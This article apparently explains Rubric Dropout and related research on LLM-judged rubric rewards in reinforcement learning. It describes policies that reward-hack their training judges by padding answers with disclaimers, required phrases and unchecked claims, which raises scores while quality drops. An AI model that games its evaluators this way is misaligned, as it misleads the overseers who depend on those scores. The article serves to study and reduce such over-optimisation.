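# Randomising rubric criteria to limit over-optimisation of LLM judges in reinforcement learning

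## Training a language model against a rubric

Randomising rubric criteria is a technique for training language models by reinforcement learning. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a second model uses to grade each answer. Normally the same list applies throughout training. With randomisation, each training step uses only a random subset of the criteria. This is meant to keep the model from learning habits that raise its score without improving its answers.

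In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the model's parameters are then updated to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute and fairly reliable, because a short program can compare the final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. Medical advice can't be checked this way. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with a rubric for each, quotes a question from a patient who recently came out of a cast after ankle surgery and whose foot turns red, without pain, when it is on the floor. Many different replies could help this patient, but even a fluent and accurate one could be a bad reply if it left out the signs of a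 blood clot, and comparing it with a stored reference answer would not reliably catch the omission.

The usual substitute for a checking program is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a mark. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, reports that such judges agree well with people in many settings, but that they tend to favour long answers and their own answers, and grade poorly on problems they could not have solved. The simplest method is to ask the judge for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10, while a rubric splits the assessment into separate criteria.

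### From verdicts to a reward

The rubric for the ankle question has 30 criteria, each worth between 5 and 10 points. One of them, worth 10, asks whether the answer gives circulation changes after surgery and the pull of gravity on the blood as the likely cause. Another, worth 5, asks whether the answer mentions that the redness usually goes away when the patient raises the foot. On each criterion the judge returns a verdict, yes or no. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

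$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The weights in the ankle rubric add up to 228, so an answer that satisfies criteria worth 171 points gets a reward of 0.75. Dividing by the total keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

Some rubrics also contain penalties, which Li and colleagues tried and then left out. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their model scored 63.2 after training with penalties and 66.2 after training without them. They attributed the difference to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Positive criteria are easier to judge, but judges still make many errors on them. When Li and colleagues compared judges with human graders on 940 criteria, a judge with 7 billion parameters reached a Cohen's kappa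 of 0.58 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), and judges with at least 30 billion parameters reached between 0.74 and 0.80. Even a good judge therefore gets some verdicts wrong, and when it wrongly marks a criterion as met, the policy receives the same reward as if it had met the criterion.

### Groups and advantages

Most experiments on rubrics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update the model from its rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO for mathematics. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that estimate with the mean reward of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's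 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the ankle question. This example uses only five of the rubric's criteria to keep the arithmetic short, and the verdicts below are invented.

| Criterion (points) | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the cause (10) | yes | yes | no | no |
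| Lists urgent warning signs (10) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Suggests safe self-care (5) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Explains how physical therapy helps (5) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Includes a disclaimer (10) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Points out of 40** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| **Reward** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Advantage** | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, which gives the advantages in the last row. Each advantage only measures how an answer's reward compares with the group's mean. Answer B leaves out the warning signs, which is a serious fault in medical advice, but training still reinforces it because its reward is above that mean.

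All four answers include a disclaimer, so they all pass that criterion, which carries 10 of the rubric's 40 points. Removing it lowers the total to 30 and changes the rewards to 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but the advantages stay the same. A criterion with the same verdict for every answer adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. The smaller total scales all four rewards by the same factor, which dividing by the standard deviation cancels. Whether all four answers pass or all four fail, the criterion does not affect which answers the update favours.

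*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that work with images, standardises each criterion's scores before combining them. Here too, a criterion contributes nothing to the update if every graded answer scores the same on it, which is common. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that many criteria are either already satisfied by every answer or not yet within the policy's ability. A criterion's weight reflects how important its author considers it, so it is a poor guide to how much the policy is currently learning from it.

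Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies differences between rewards more when the answers in a group differ less, an effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for right-or-wrong rewards. Later in training, for example, all four answers might satisfy the same five criteria, except that one omits the self-care advice. The rewards would then be 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.875. The answer without the advice would get an advantage of −1.73, larger in size than any in the table, even though that criterion is worth only 5 of the 40 points. As a policy improves, its training therefore depends on whichever criteria its answers still differ on, whether or not they are important. Once the answers no longer differ on any criterion, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

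### Where the rubrics come from

Rubrics were used to test models before anyone trained on them at scale. Wolfe thinks their rise in evaluation is hard to credit to any single paper, because grading instructions grew more detailed over time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace rubric-based training back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which the same written principles guided the feedback a model received on every prompt. Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, used written rules directly as part of the reward in safety training.

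The present form, in which each prompt has its own rubric and the judge's verdicts are the reward, dates largely from July 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI applied it to medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 prompts in each field and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO on groups of 16 answers and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a model trained on a single overall mark from the judge, their best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

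The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark. The weighted sum did somewhat worse, but it is easier to interpret, and RubricHub later used it. gpt-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench test, so a policy could have gained on both merely by learning what gpt-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, but it is firmer evidence that the model itself improved, because that test has an answer key.

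Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of rubrics. A model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on a held-out part of HealthBench. Training on machine-written rubrics gave 35.9% if the model writing them had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. These findings favoured writing rubrics by machine, in bulk, with one for each prompt.

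To build RubricHub, a large set of rubrics, Li and colleagues had several leading models draft criteria from a reference answer and then merged the drafts. In a last stage, a model compared two strong answers and added stricter criteria that might distinguish them. This stage is needed because a strong policy has nothing left to learn from a rubric that every good answer fully satisfies. Training on these rubrics works, at least by the usual measure. Reinforcement learning alone raised the pretrained Qwen3-14B base model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. With a round of ordinary fine-tuning first, the model reached 69.3, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

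The rubrics have also become long. Those of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubrics in RubricHub's medical portion have between 8 and 67 criteria, with a mean of about 30. Many of these criteria concern medical content. The ankle rubric, for example, rewards answers that cover the effect of immobility on the calf muscles, describe the signs of infection or a clot, and advise telling the surgeon. Other criteria would fit almost any medical question, such as those for plain language, a clear order of points, cautious wording or a disclaimer. Li and colleagues had instructed the models writing the rubrics not to produce generic, reusable criteria, but they still produced some. Yang and colleagues observe that templates such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur from prompt to prompt, so one simple habit,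 such as opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, can earn points across prompts.

The last five criteria of the ankle rubric require the exact phrases "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a disclaimer containing the words "I am an AI assistant", a numbered list with bold headings, and a section titled "What to Expect Next". Together they are worth 42 of the rubric's 228 points. They probably come from the hardening stage, whose instructions call for concrete checks such as following a format exactly. These criteria leave a judge little room for error, but a policy can learn to satisfy them without gaining any knowledge about ankles.

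### Over-optimisation

When a reward only approximates answer quality, reinforcement learning can over-optimise it, that is, train past the point where a higher reward still indicates better answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation at OpenAI before rubric rewards existed in their present form. Rewards then came from reward models, which are networks trained on many comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human comparisons were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and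 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model while tracking the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell, while the score from the small model, the one the policy was trained on, went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

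in which $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiment. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Beyond that distance, further training does harm by the gold model's standard, and nothing in the training reward gives it away.

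Bigger reward models and more comparison data improved gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and Yang and colleagues report it for rubric rewards.

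A reward model returns a single number, but a rubric reward is a sum of separate verdicts, so whoever runs the training can leave some of them out at any step without needing more output from the judge. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion reliably raises the reward only if that criterion always counts. If the criteria that count changed at random from step to step, would the policy still learn to exploit the judge, or would writing better answers become the easier way to earn the reward?

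## How judge scores and answer quality come apart

Researchers check whether a policy is exploiting its training judge by having a stronger, more expensive model, the reference judge, grade the same answers against the same criteria. Yang and colleagues' reference judge costs about 20 times as much as their training judge, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for scoring every answer during training. Because the reference judge's verdicts never enter the reward, training does not directly push the policy to exploit that judge's errors.

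### Measures of divergence

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. The training judge passes an answer on eight of them, and the reference judge passes it on five, including four that the training judge also passed.

| | Reference judge: yes | Reference judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Training judge: yes** | 4 | 4 |
| **Training judge: no** | 1 | 1 |

The judge gap is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's, here 80% minus 50%, or 30 points. Overclaim is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects, here 40%. Underclaim is the share that the training judge rejects and the reference judge accepts, here 10%. Criteria on which the judges agree add the same amount to both scores, so

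$$\text{judge gap} = \text{overclaim} - \text{underclaim}$$

When criteria have different weights, the equation holds only if each disagreement counts in proportion to its criterion's weight. The gap alone can hide a lot of disagreement, since a judge with 40% overclaim and 40% underclaim would have no gap. In practice underclaim tends to be small. Yang and colleagues graded the answers of an 8-billion-parameter policy after 600 steps of ordinary medical training and found 41.5% overclaim and 2.5% underclaim. Nearly all of the 39-point difference in pass rates was credit that the reference judge would not have given.

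Overclaim includes false credit that the policy was already getting before training. The exploitation rate covers only credit gained during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure it as the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of reference judges rejects. If the training judge now passes two criteria that it failed earlier in training, and the panel rejects one of them, the exploitation rate is 50%, regardless of the verdicts on the other criteria.

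All of these numbers change during training, so comparing two runs also requires a rule for when to measure. Yang and colleagues grade the policy every 20 steps and report two figures. The peak is the highest reference score at any checkpoint in the first 600 steps, and the late-training average is the mean over steps 400 to 600. If the average is well below the peak, the policy got worse with further training, at least according to the reference judge. The peak slightly overstates the policy's quality because it is the highest of about thirty noisy measurements, and finding it requires running the reference judge. The late-training average is closer to what a developer would get by training for a fixed time and relying on the training judge.

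### Could the judges' own bias explain it?

The typical sign of over-optimisation is a training judge's score that keeps rising while the reference score peaks and falls, as Gao and colleagues found for reward models and Yang and colleagues for rubrics. A gap between the two scores can also arise because the training judge is lenient or the reference judge is strict. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which plants known biases in judges, writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. A constant bias moves the judge's whole curve up or down without changing its slope, so a lenient judge and a strict one would show the same large gap at the first and last checkpoints. Yang and colleagues therefore look only at whether the curves diverge and draw no conclusion from the size of the gap.

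Real judges do not add a fixed number of points. They make mistakes at certain rates, and Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, restates a classical result on measurement error that covers this case. Li applies it to judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task, but the algebra is the same for criteria. Let $p$ be the share of criteria that an answer truly satisfies, $T$ the probability that the judge passes a satisfied criterion, and $F$ the probability that it passes an unsatisfied one. The judge's expected score is

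$$q = F + (T - F)\,p$$

If $T$ and $F$ stay constant, a change of $\Delta p$ in true quality changes the score by $(T - F)\,\Delta p$. A judge that passes 90% of satisfied criteria and 10% of unsatisfied ones would record a 10-point improvement as 8 points. The errors shrink the change, but they cannot reverse it as long as $T$ is larger than $F$. So if one judge's curve rises while the other's falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed along with the policy. (These rates are averages over criteria, so they can also change because the policy now satisfies a different mix of criteria, some easier to judge than others.)

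When the two judges' scores diverge, the usual explanation is that the training judge's $F$ rose because the policy learned which unsatisfied criteria that judge will pass. A drop in the reference judge's $T$ could also make the scores diverge. Suppose the share of truly satisfied criteria rises from 50% to 60%, but the answers become so long that the reference judge starts to overlook correct points, and its $T$ drops from 90% to 70%. If its $F$ stays at 10%, its score falls from 50% to 46% even though the answers improved. Yang and colleagues concede that diverging curves alone can't rule this out. They also examined the answers and the criteria that the training judge overclaimed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

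The worry is realistic because a fixed judge's errors depend on whose work it is grading. Li had language models judge code patches from 35 submissions by coding agents, where running the tests shows whether a patch works. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. One judge also ranked a customer-service agent below another that scored nine points lower on the benchmark, because the judge penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores. Nobody had trained these agents against the judges, and training against a judge pushes a policy much harder towards that judge's errors.

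A reference judge can also err in the policy's favour, so a rising reference score doesn't prove that answers are improving. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they also used as the reference judge. In some of their runs, the policy learned a way of writing that misled the reference judge too, and the reference score rose without better answers. A panel of models from different companies gives some protection because an answer has to mislead all of them, although the models may make the same mistakes.

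### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, used such a panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts from RubricHub, using GRPO with 16 answers per group. In each field, they did one run with a weak training judge (gpt-4o-mini) and an otherwise identical run with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). The panel graded answers to 300 prompts throughout training. A newly credited criterion counted as exploited only if all three panel members rejected it.

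Before training, they measured both judges' error rates against the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. The table lists those error rates alongside the training results.

| Field | Training judge | Overclaim before training | Underclaim before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | gpt-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
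| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 4.8% | 3.2% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | gpt-4o-mini (weak) | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 5.5% | 2.4% | stayed at 19–28% |

In medicine, the weak judge wrongly passed about one in ten criteria on ordinary answers. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the criteria that this judge newly credited. Part of the difference arises because the second rate counts only criteria the policy used to fail, which probably include many of the harder ones. The rest comes from selection, since a false pass raises an answer's advantage as much as a real improvement does. The second rate's rise during training means that a shrinking share of each further reward gain was real. It doesn't show that the policy was getting better at exploiting the judge, because the rate would also rise if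 real improvements ran out while false credit continued at the same pace.

Answer quality suffered less than one might expect from these percentages. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By these rubric-based measures, even training with the weak judge improved the policy overall, though over-optimisation reversed the last part of the improvement.

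Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored their answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could change with another random seed, but the difference between the judges is large and appears in both fields.

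Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with judges that give one overall mark from 0 to 9. When the training judge marked without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the full 9 from it while the reference judge's marks fell. Bigger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak in the reference judge's marks and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the reference judge brought its marks closer to the reference judge's on a fixed test set, but the policies still learned to exploit it. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation during training.

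To test the panel's reliability, Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which weighs passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel members. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges, even though all three panel members had to reject a criterion before it counted. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, so the comparison doesn't show whether the panel's errors change as a policy trains.

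### What the judges got wrong

For each exploited criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence, without mentioning the topic, which requirement the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error kept coming back:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria.** The criterion asks for two things and the judge accepts one, or it asks for three explained examples and the judge accepts a bare list.
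- **Treating the implicit as explicit.** The judge credits a statement that the answer never makes but that seems to follow from the context, or it accepts a recommendation that lacks the required reason.
- **Loose matching.** The judge accepts a related concept in place of the one the criterion names, or it checks only that the answer is on the right topic.

The ankle rubric's criterion on the cause of the redness is prone to the first error because it names both circulation and gravity. A judge that makes this error might give all 10 points to an answer that mentions only poor circulation. An answer that briefly mentions many topics can earn many points this way.

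### Detecting the turning point without a reference judge

A developer who can't run a panel needs another way to tell when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, which doesn't require a judge. They first have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions. The gap is the difference between the log-probability the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in its instructions and the log-probability it assigns to them with only the original prompt. It shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

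Under the strong judge, the gap narrowed throughout training. Under the weak judge, it stopped narrowing and began to widen around the time the panel's score peaked. Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score had an absolute value of at least 0.91. In the weak-judge medical runs, the gap for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies was smallest at the checkpoint that the panel scored highest, and for the 32-billion-parameter policy it was smallest 75 steps earlier. Stopping where the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training judge's score was highest.

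The method works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can read. Before training, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75 when the rubric was in the instructions, about twice the best score the weak-judge run reached without it. Those answers provide a steady target that doesn't depend on the training judge's errors. Answer length doesn't explain the result, because answers grew more under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing. But the target answers are written to satisfy the rubric, so faults in the rubric won't show up in the self-internalisation gap.

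### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if no criterion covers what is wrong with it. Overclaim and the exploitation rate don't measure this, because both judges use the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel judge pairs of answers to 500 medical prompts with and without the rubrics. Each pair had one answer from the untrained policy and one from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them.

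The same three models gave both sets of preferences, so a weak judge can't explain the difference between them. A stronger judge did reduce the harm. To compare all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues had one panel member, GPT-5.4, rate overall quality from 1 to 7 without rubrics. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong judge. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. GPT-5.4 still preferred the untrained policy in all four runs. Training had made the answers more complete but worse on qualities such as accuracy and concision.

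To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, held 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, held 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because someone writing a rubric can list what a good answer should mention but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

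The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the policy satisfied more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, its answers made more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims showed no link to the number of criteria satisfied. When few criteria penalise errors, adding ten claims can easily raise the score even if one is false. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, but one comparison supports it. On HealthBench, where absence-based criteria hold 22.5% of the weight, verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of prompts that had a clear winner, compared with 27.8% for RubricHub's rubrics. The prompts also differ, so the balance of criteria may not be the only cause.

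*RubricBench* (2026) separates the effect of the rubric from that of the judge more directly, by giving the same evaluator different rubrics. A Gemini model was right 83.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54.0% with model-written ones. Human evaluators also did worse with the model-written rubrics. This is a concern for rubric training, which relies heavily on such rubrics.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

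*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine, using a different policy, Qwen3-4B, and three training runs per method. After ordinary rubric training, the policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs they decided. Judge error also grew, from about a quarter to nearly half, measured as the share of the physicians' criteria that a judge from the training judge's family passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed.

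But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to how the reward adds up criteria than to missing criteria. In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing the most important decision. In an experiment on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

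The next experiment kept every criterion word for word but sorted the criteria into a few groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it satisfied every criterion in that group. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single mark recovered slightly more, in line with the advantage Gunjal and colleagues had found for that method. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone wasn't the problem.

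Since no criterion had changed, missing criteria can't explain that third of the loss, but they may well explain part of the rest. In the same experiment on the untrained model's answers, recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test didn't lower the weighted sum, because no criterion forbade it. How much each cause contributes also depends on the field. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little, and in creative writing there was no reversal, as judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in almost every pair.

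Dropping criteria at random keeps the weighted sum and adds no new criteria. It might make it harder for a policy to exploit a judge's errors on particular criteria, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

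## How random criterion dropping works

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, changes only how the reward is calculated, leaving the judge, the rubric and the update rule as they were. The method's only setting is the dropout fraction $f$, the share of a rubric's criteria left out of the reward at each step. Most experiments used an $f$ of about 30% or 50%.

### One training step

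For each prompt, a step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, 16 in Yang and colleagues' experiments.
2. The training judge grades each answer on every criterion, in one call per answer.
3. The training code draws a mask, the random choice of which criteria count. It drops a fraction $f$ of them, rounded to a whole number, but always keeps at least three.
4. The code computes each answer's reward from the kept criteria only.
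5. It converts these rewards into advantages in the usual way.
6. GRPO updates the policy.

If $m_k$ is 1 when the mask keeps criterion $k$ and 0 when it drops it, and $s_{k,i}$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $i$, the reward is

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_{k,i}}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The minimum of three criteria matters only for short rubrics. The shortest rubric in RubricHub's medical portion has eight criteria, and dropping 60% of them still leaves three.

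The four invented answers to the ankle question show what a mask can do. With $f$ at 40%, each mask drops two of the five criteria.

| Advantage when the reward leaves out | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Cause and physical therapy | +1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 |
| Warning signs and physical therapy | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

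Training with the full rubric reinforces answer B even though it omits the warning signs. When the mask drops the criteria for the cause and physical therapy, training discourages B and reinforces C, which lists the warning signs. When the mask drops the criterion for the warning signs, B scores as well as A. A single mask can therefore improve the training signal or make it worse, and any benefit has to build up over many steps. The policy's input includes neither the rubric nor the mask, so it can't tailor an answer to the criteria that remain.

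Evaluation always uses the full rubric. Otherwise two checkpoints could score differently only because their masks differed. Since the judge grades every criterion anyway, the code can also record the full-rubric reward throughout training without extra judge calls.

### Why a group shares one mask

All answers to a prompt get the same mask at a given step. The code seeds the random draw with a hash (a number computed from other data) of the prompt's identifier and the step number, so different machines scoring the answers compute the same mask. It draws a new mask at each step.

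If each answer had a separate mask, equally good answers could get different rewards by chance. Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight, each mask keeps three, and two answers both satisfy criteria 1, 2 and 3 but fail the rest. The full rubric would give them equal scores. With separate masks, one answer might be scored on criteria 1, 2 and 3 and get a reward of 1, while the other is scored on criteria 4, 5 and 6 and gets 0. The two rewards would differ 59% of the time. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1, so training would strongly favour one of two equivalent answers. With a shared mask, their rewards are always equal and both advantages are zero.

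Separate masks could even give the worse answer the higher score. If the first answer also satisfied criterion 4, it would still score lower than the second 13% of the time. This could not happen under a shared mask, because the first answer would satisfy every criterion the second does.

Rankings can still be unfair when answers share a mask. If one answer satisfied criteria 1 to 3 and another satisfied criteria 4 to 6, any mask that kept three criteria would rank one above the other, although each satisfies three of the six. But the winner would have done better on the criteria that counted at that step, and other masks would favour the other answer just as often.

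### The normaliser cancels

The reward formula divides by the total weight of the kept criteria, which varies from mask to mask. With a shared mask, this divisor has no effect on the update, so the variation does not make some steps count more than others.

To see this, let $c_i = \sum_k m_k w_k s_{k,i}$ be the points that answer $i$ earns on the kept criteria, and let $Z$ be any positive number that is the same for the whole group. If the reward is $c_i / Z$, then the group's mean reward is $\bar c / Z$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma_c / Z$. The advantage is

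$$A_i = \frac{c_i/Z - \bar c/Z}{\sigma_c/Z} = \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

and $Z$ has disappeared. The result holds whenever the answers' points are not all equal. It makes no difference whether the code divides by the kept weight, by the weight of the full rubric or by nothing at all, so there is no normaliser to tune. With separate masks, each answer would have its own $Z$ and the cancellation would fail.

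In practice it is slightly inexact, because training code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a study of ways to combine criterion scores, uses a constant of 0.0001. For the masked ankle rewards above, a constant of that size would change the advantages by less than 0.05%. A training method that did not divide by the standard deviation would need more care, because a mask that kept little weight would magnify the differences between answers.

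### Why it might discourage shortcuts

In a fixed rubric, a habit that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" earns reward at every step. If the mask drops half the criteria, it earns reward only half the time. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy can then score reliably only by answering the question.

But the mask drops criteria about medical content just as often as generic ones, so the argument also depends on the assumption that a shortcut satisfies one or two criteria while a real improvement satisfies many. If the mask drops 15 of a rubric's 30 criteria, a habit that satisfies one criterion is rewarded at 50% of steps, while an improvement that satisfies five is rewarded at 98% of steps, because a mask rarely drops all five.

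A policy that learned the shortcut of supplying the wording and formatting required by the last five criteria of the real ankle rubric would also be rewarded at 98% of steps. Near-duplicate criteria cause a similar problem, so Yang and colleagues also propose Block Dropout, which drops criteria of similar meaning together.

Averaged over many masks, each criterion keeps its relative weight in the points an answer earns. The shortcut therefore still earns extra points on average, so any benefit has to come from how the reward varies between masks. Yang and colleagues compare random criterion dropping with neuron dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, but they call the comparison a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

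The effect of dropout also depends on how often the policy trains on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026), which presents a method for repairing rubrics before training, describes Rubric Dropout as preventing the policy from optimising the same rubric twice. Yet Yang and colleagues' main comparisons cover 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes through the prompts, so most prompts appear only once with or without dropout. In those runs, the masks could make rewards irregular mainly for criteria that recur across prompts. The argument for dropout concerns these generic templates, so the short runs are still a suitable test of it, but they provide less evidence about shortcuts that are specific to one rubric.

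### What it would take to save on judging

Rubric Dropout doesn't change the number of judge calls. With $f$ at 50%, the judge grades all 30 criteria and the reward uses 15 of them. Drawing the mask before the call would avoid grading the dropped criteria, but how much this saves would depend on whether the judge grades criteria separately or together.

If the judge grades each criterion separately, the number of calls falls in proportion to $f$. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured about 25 hours of judge time in one training run with an 8-billion-parameter judge that graded this way. Replacing it with a small classifier that reads a 1.7-billion-parameter model's internal activations cut judge time to 2.3 hours. The run itself became only about a fifth shorter because many judge calls run in parallel, so making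 fewer calls would reduce compute more than training time.

Grading criteria together is cheaper than grading them separately, but the saving is not proportional to the reduction in calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), separate grading took 4.9 times as many requests as joint grading but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much across three judges. This is mainly because a judge writes its reasoning and an explanation for each criterion either way, and this output made up 68% to 88% of the cost of joint grading. Removing half the criteria from a joint prompt could therefore reduce the cost substantially.

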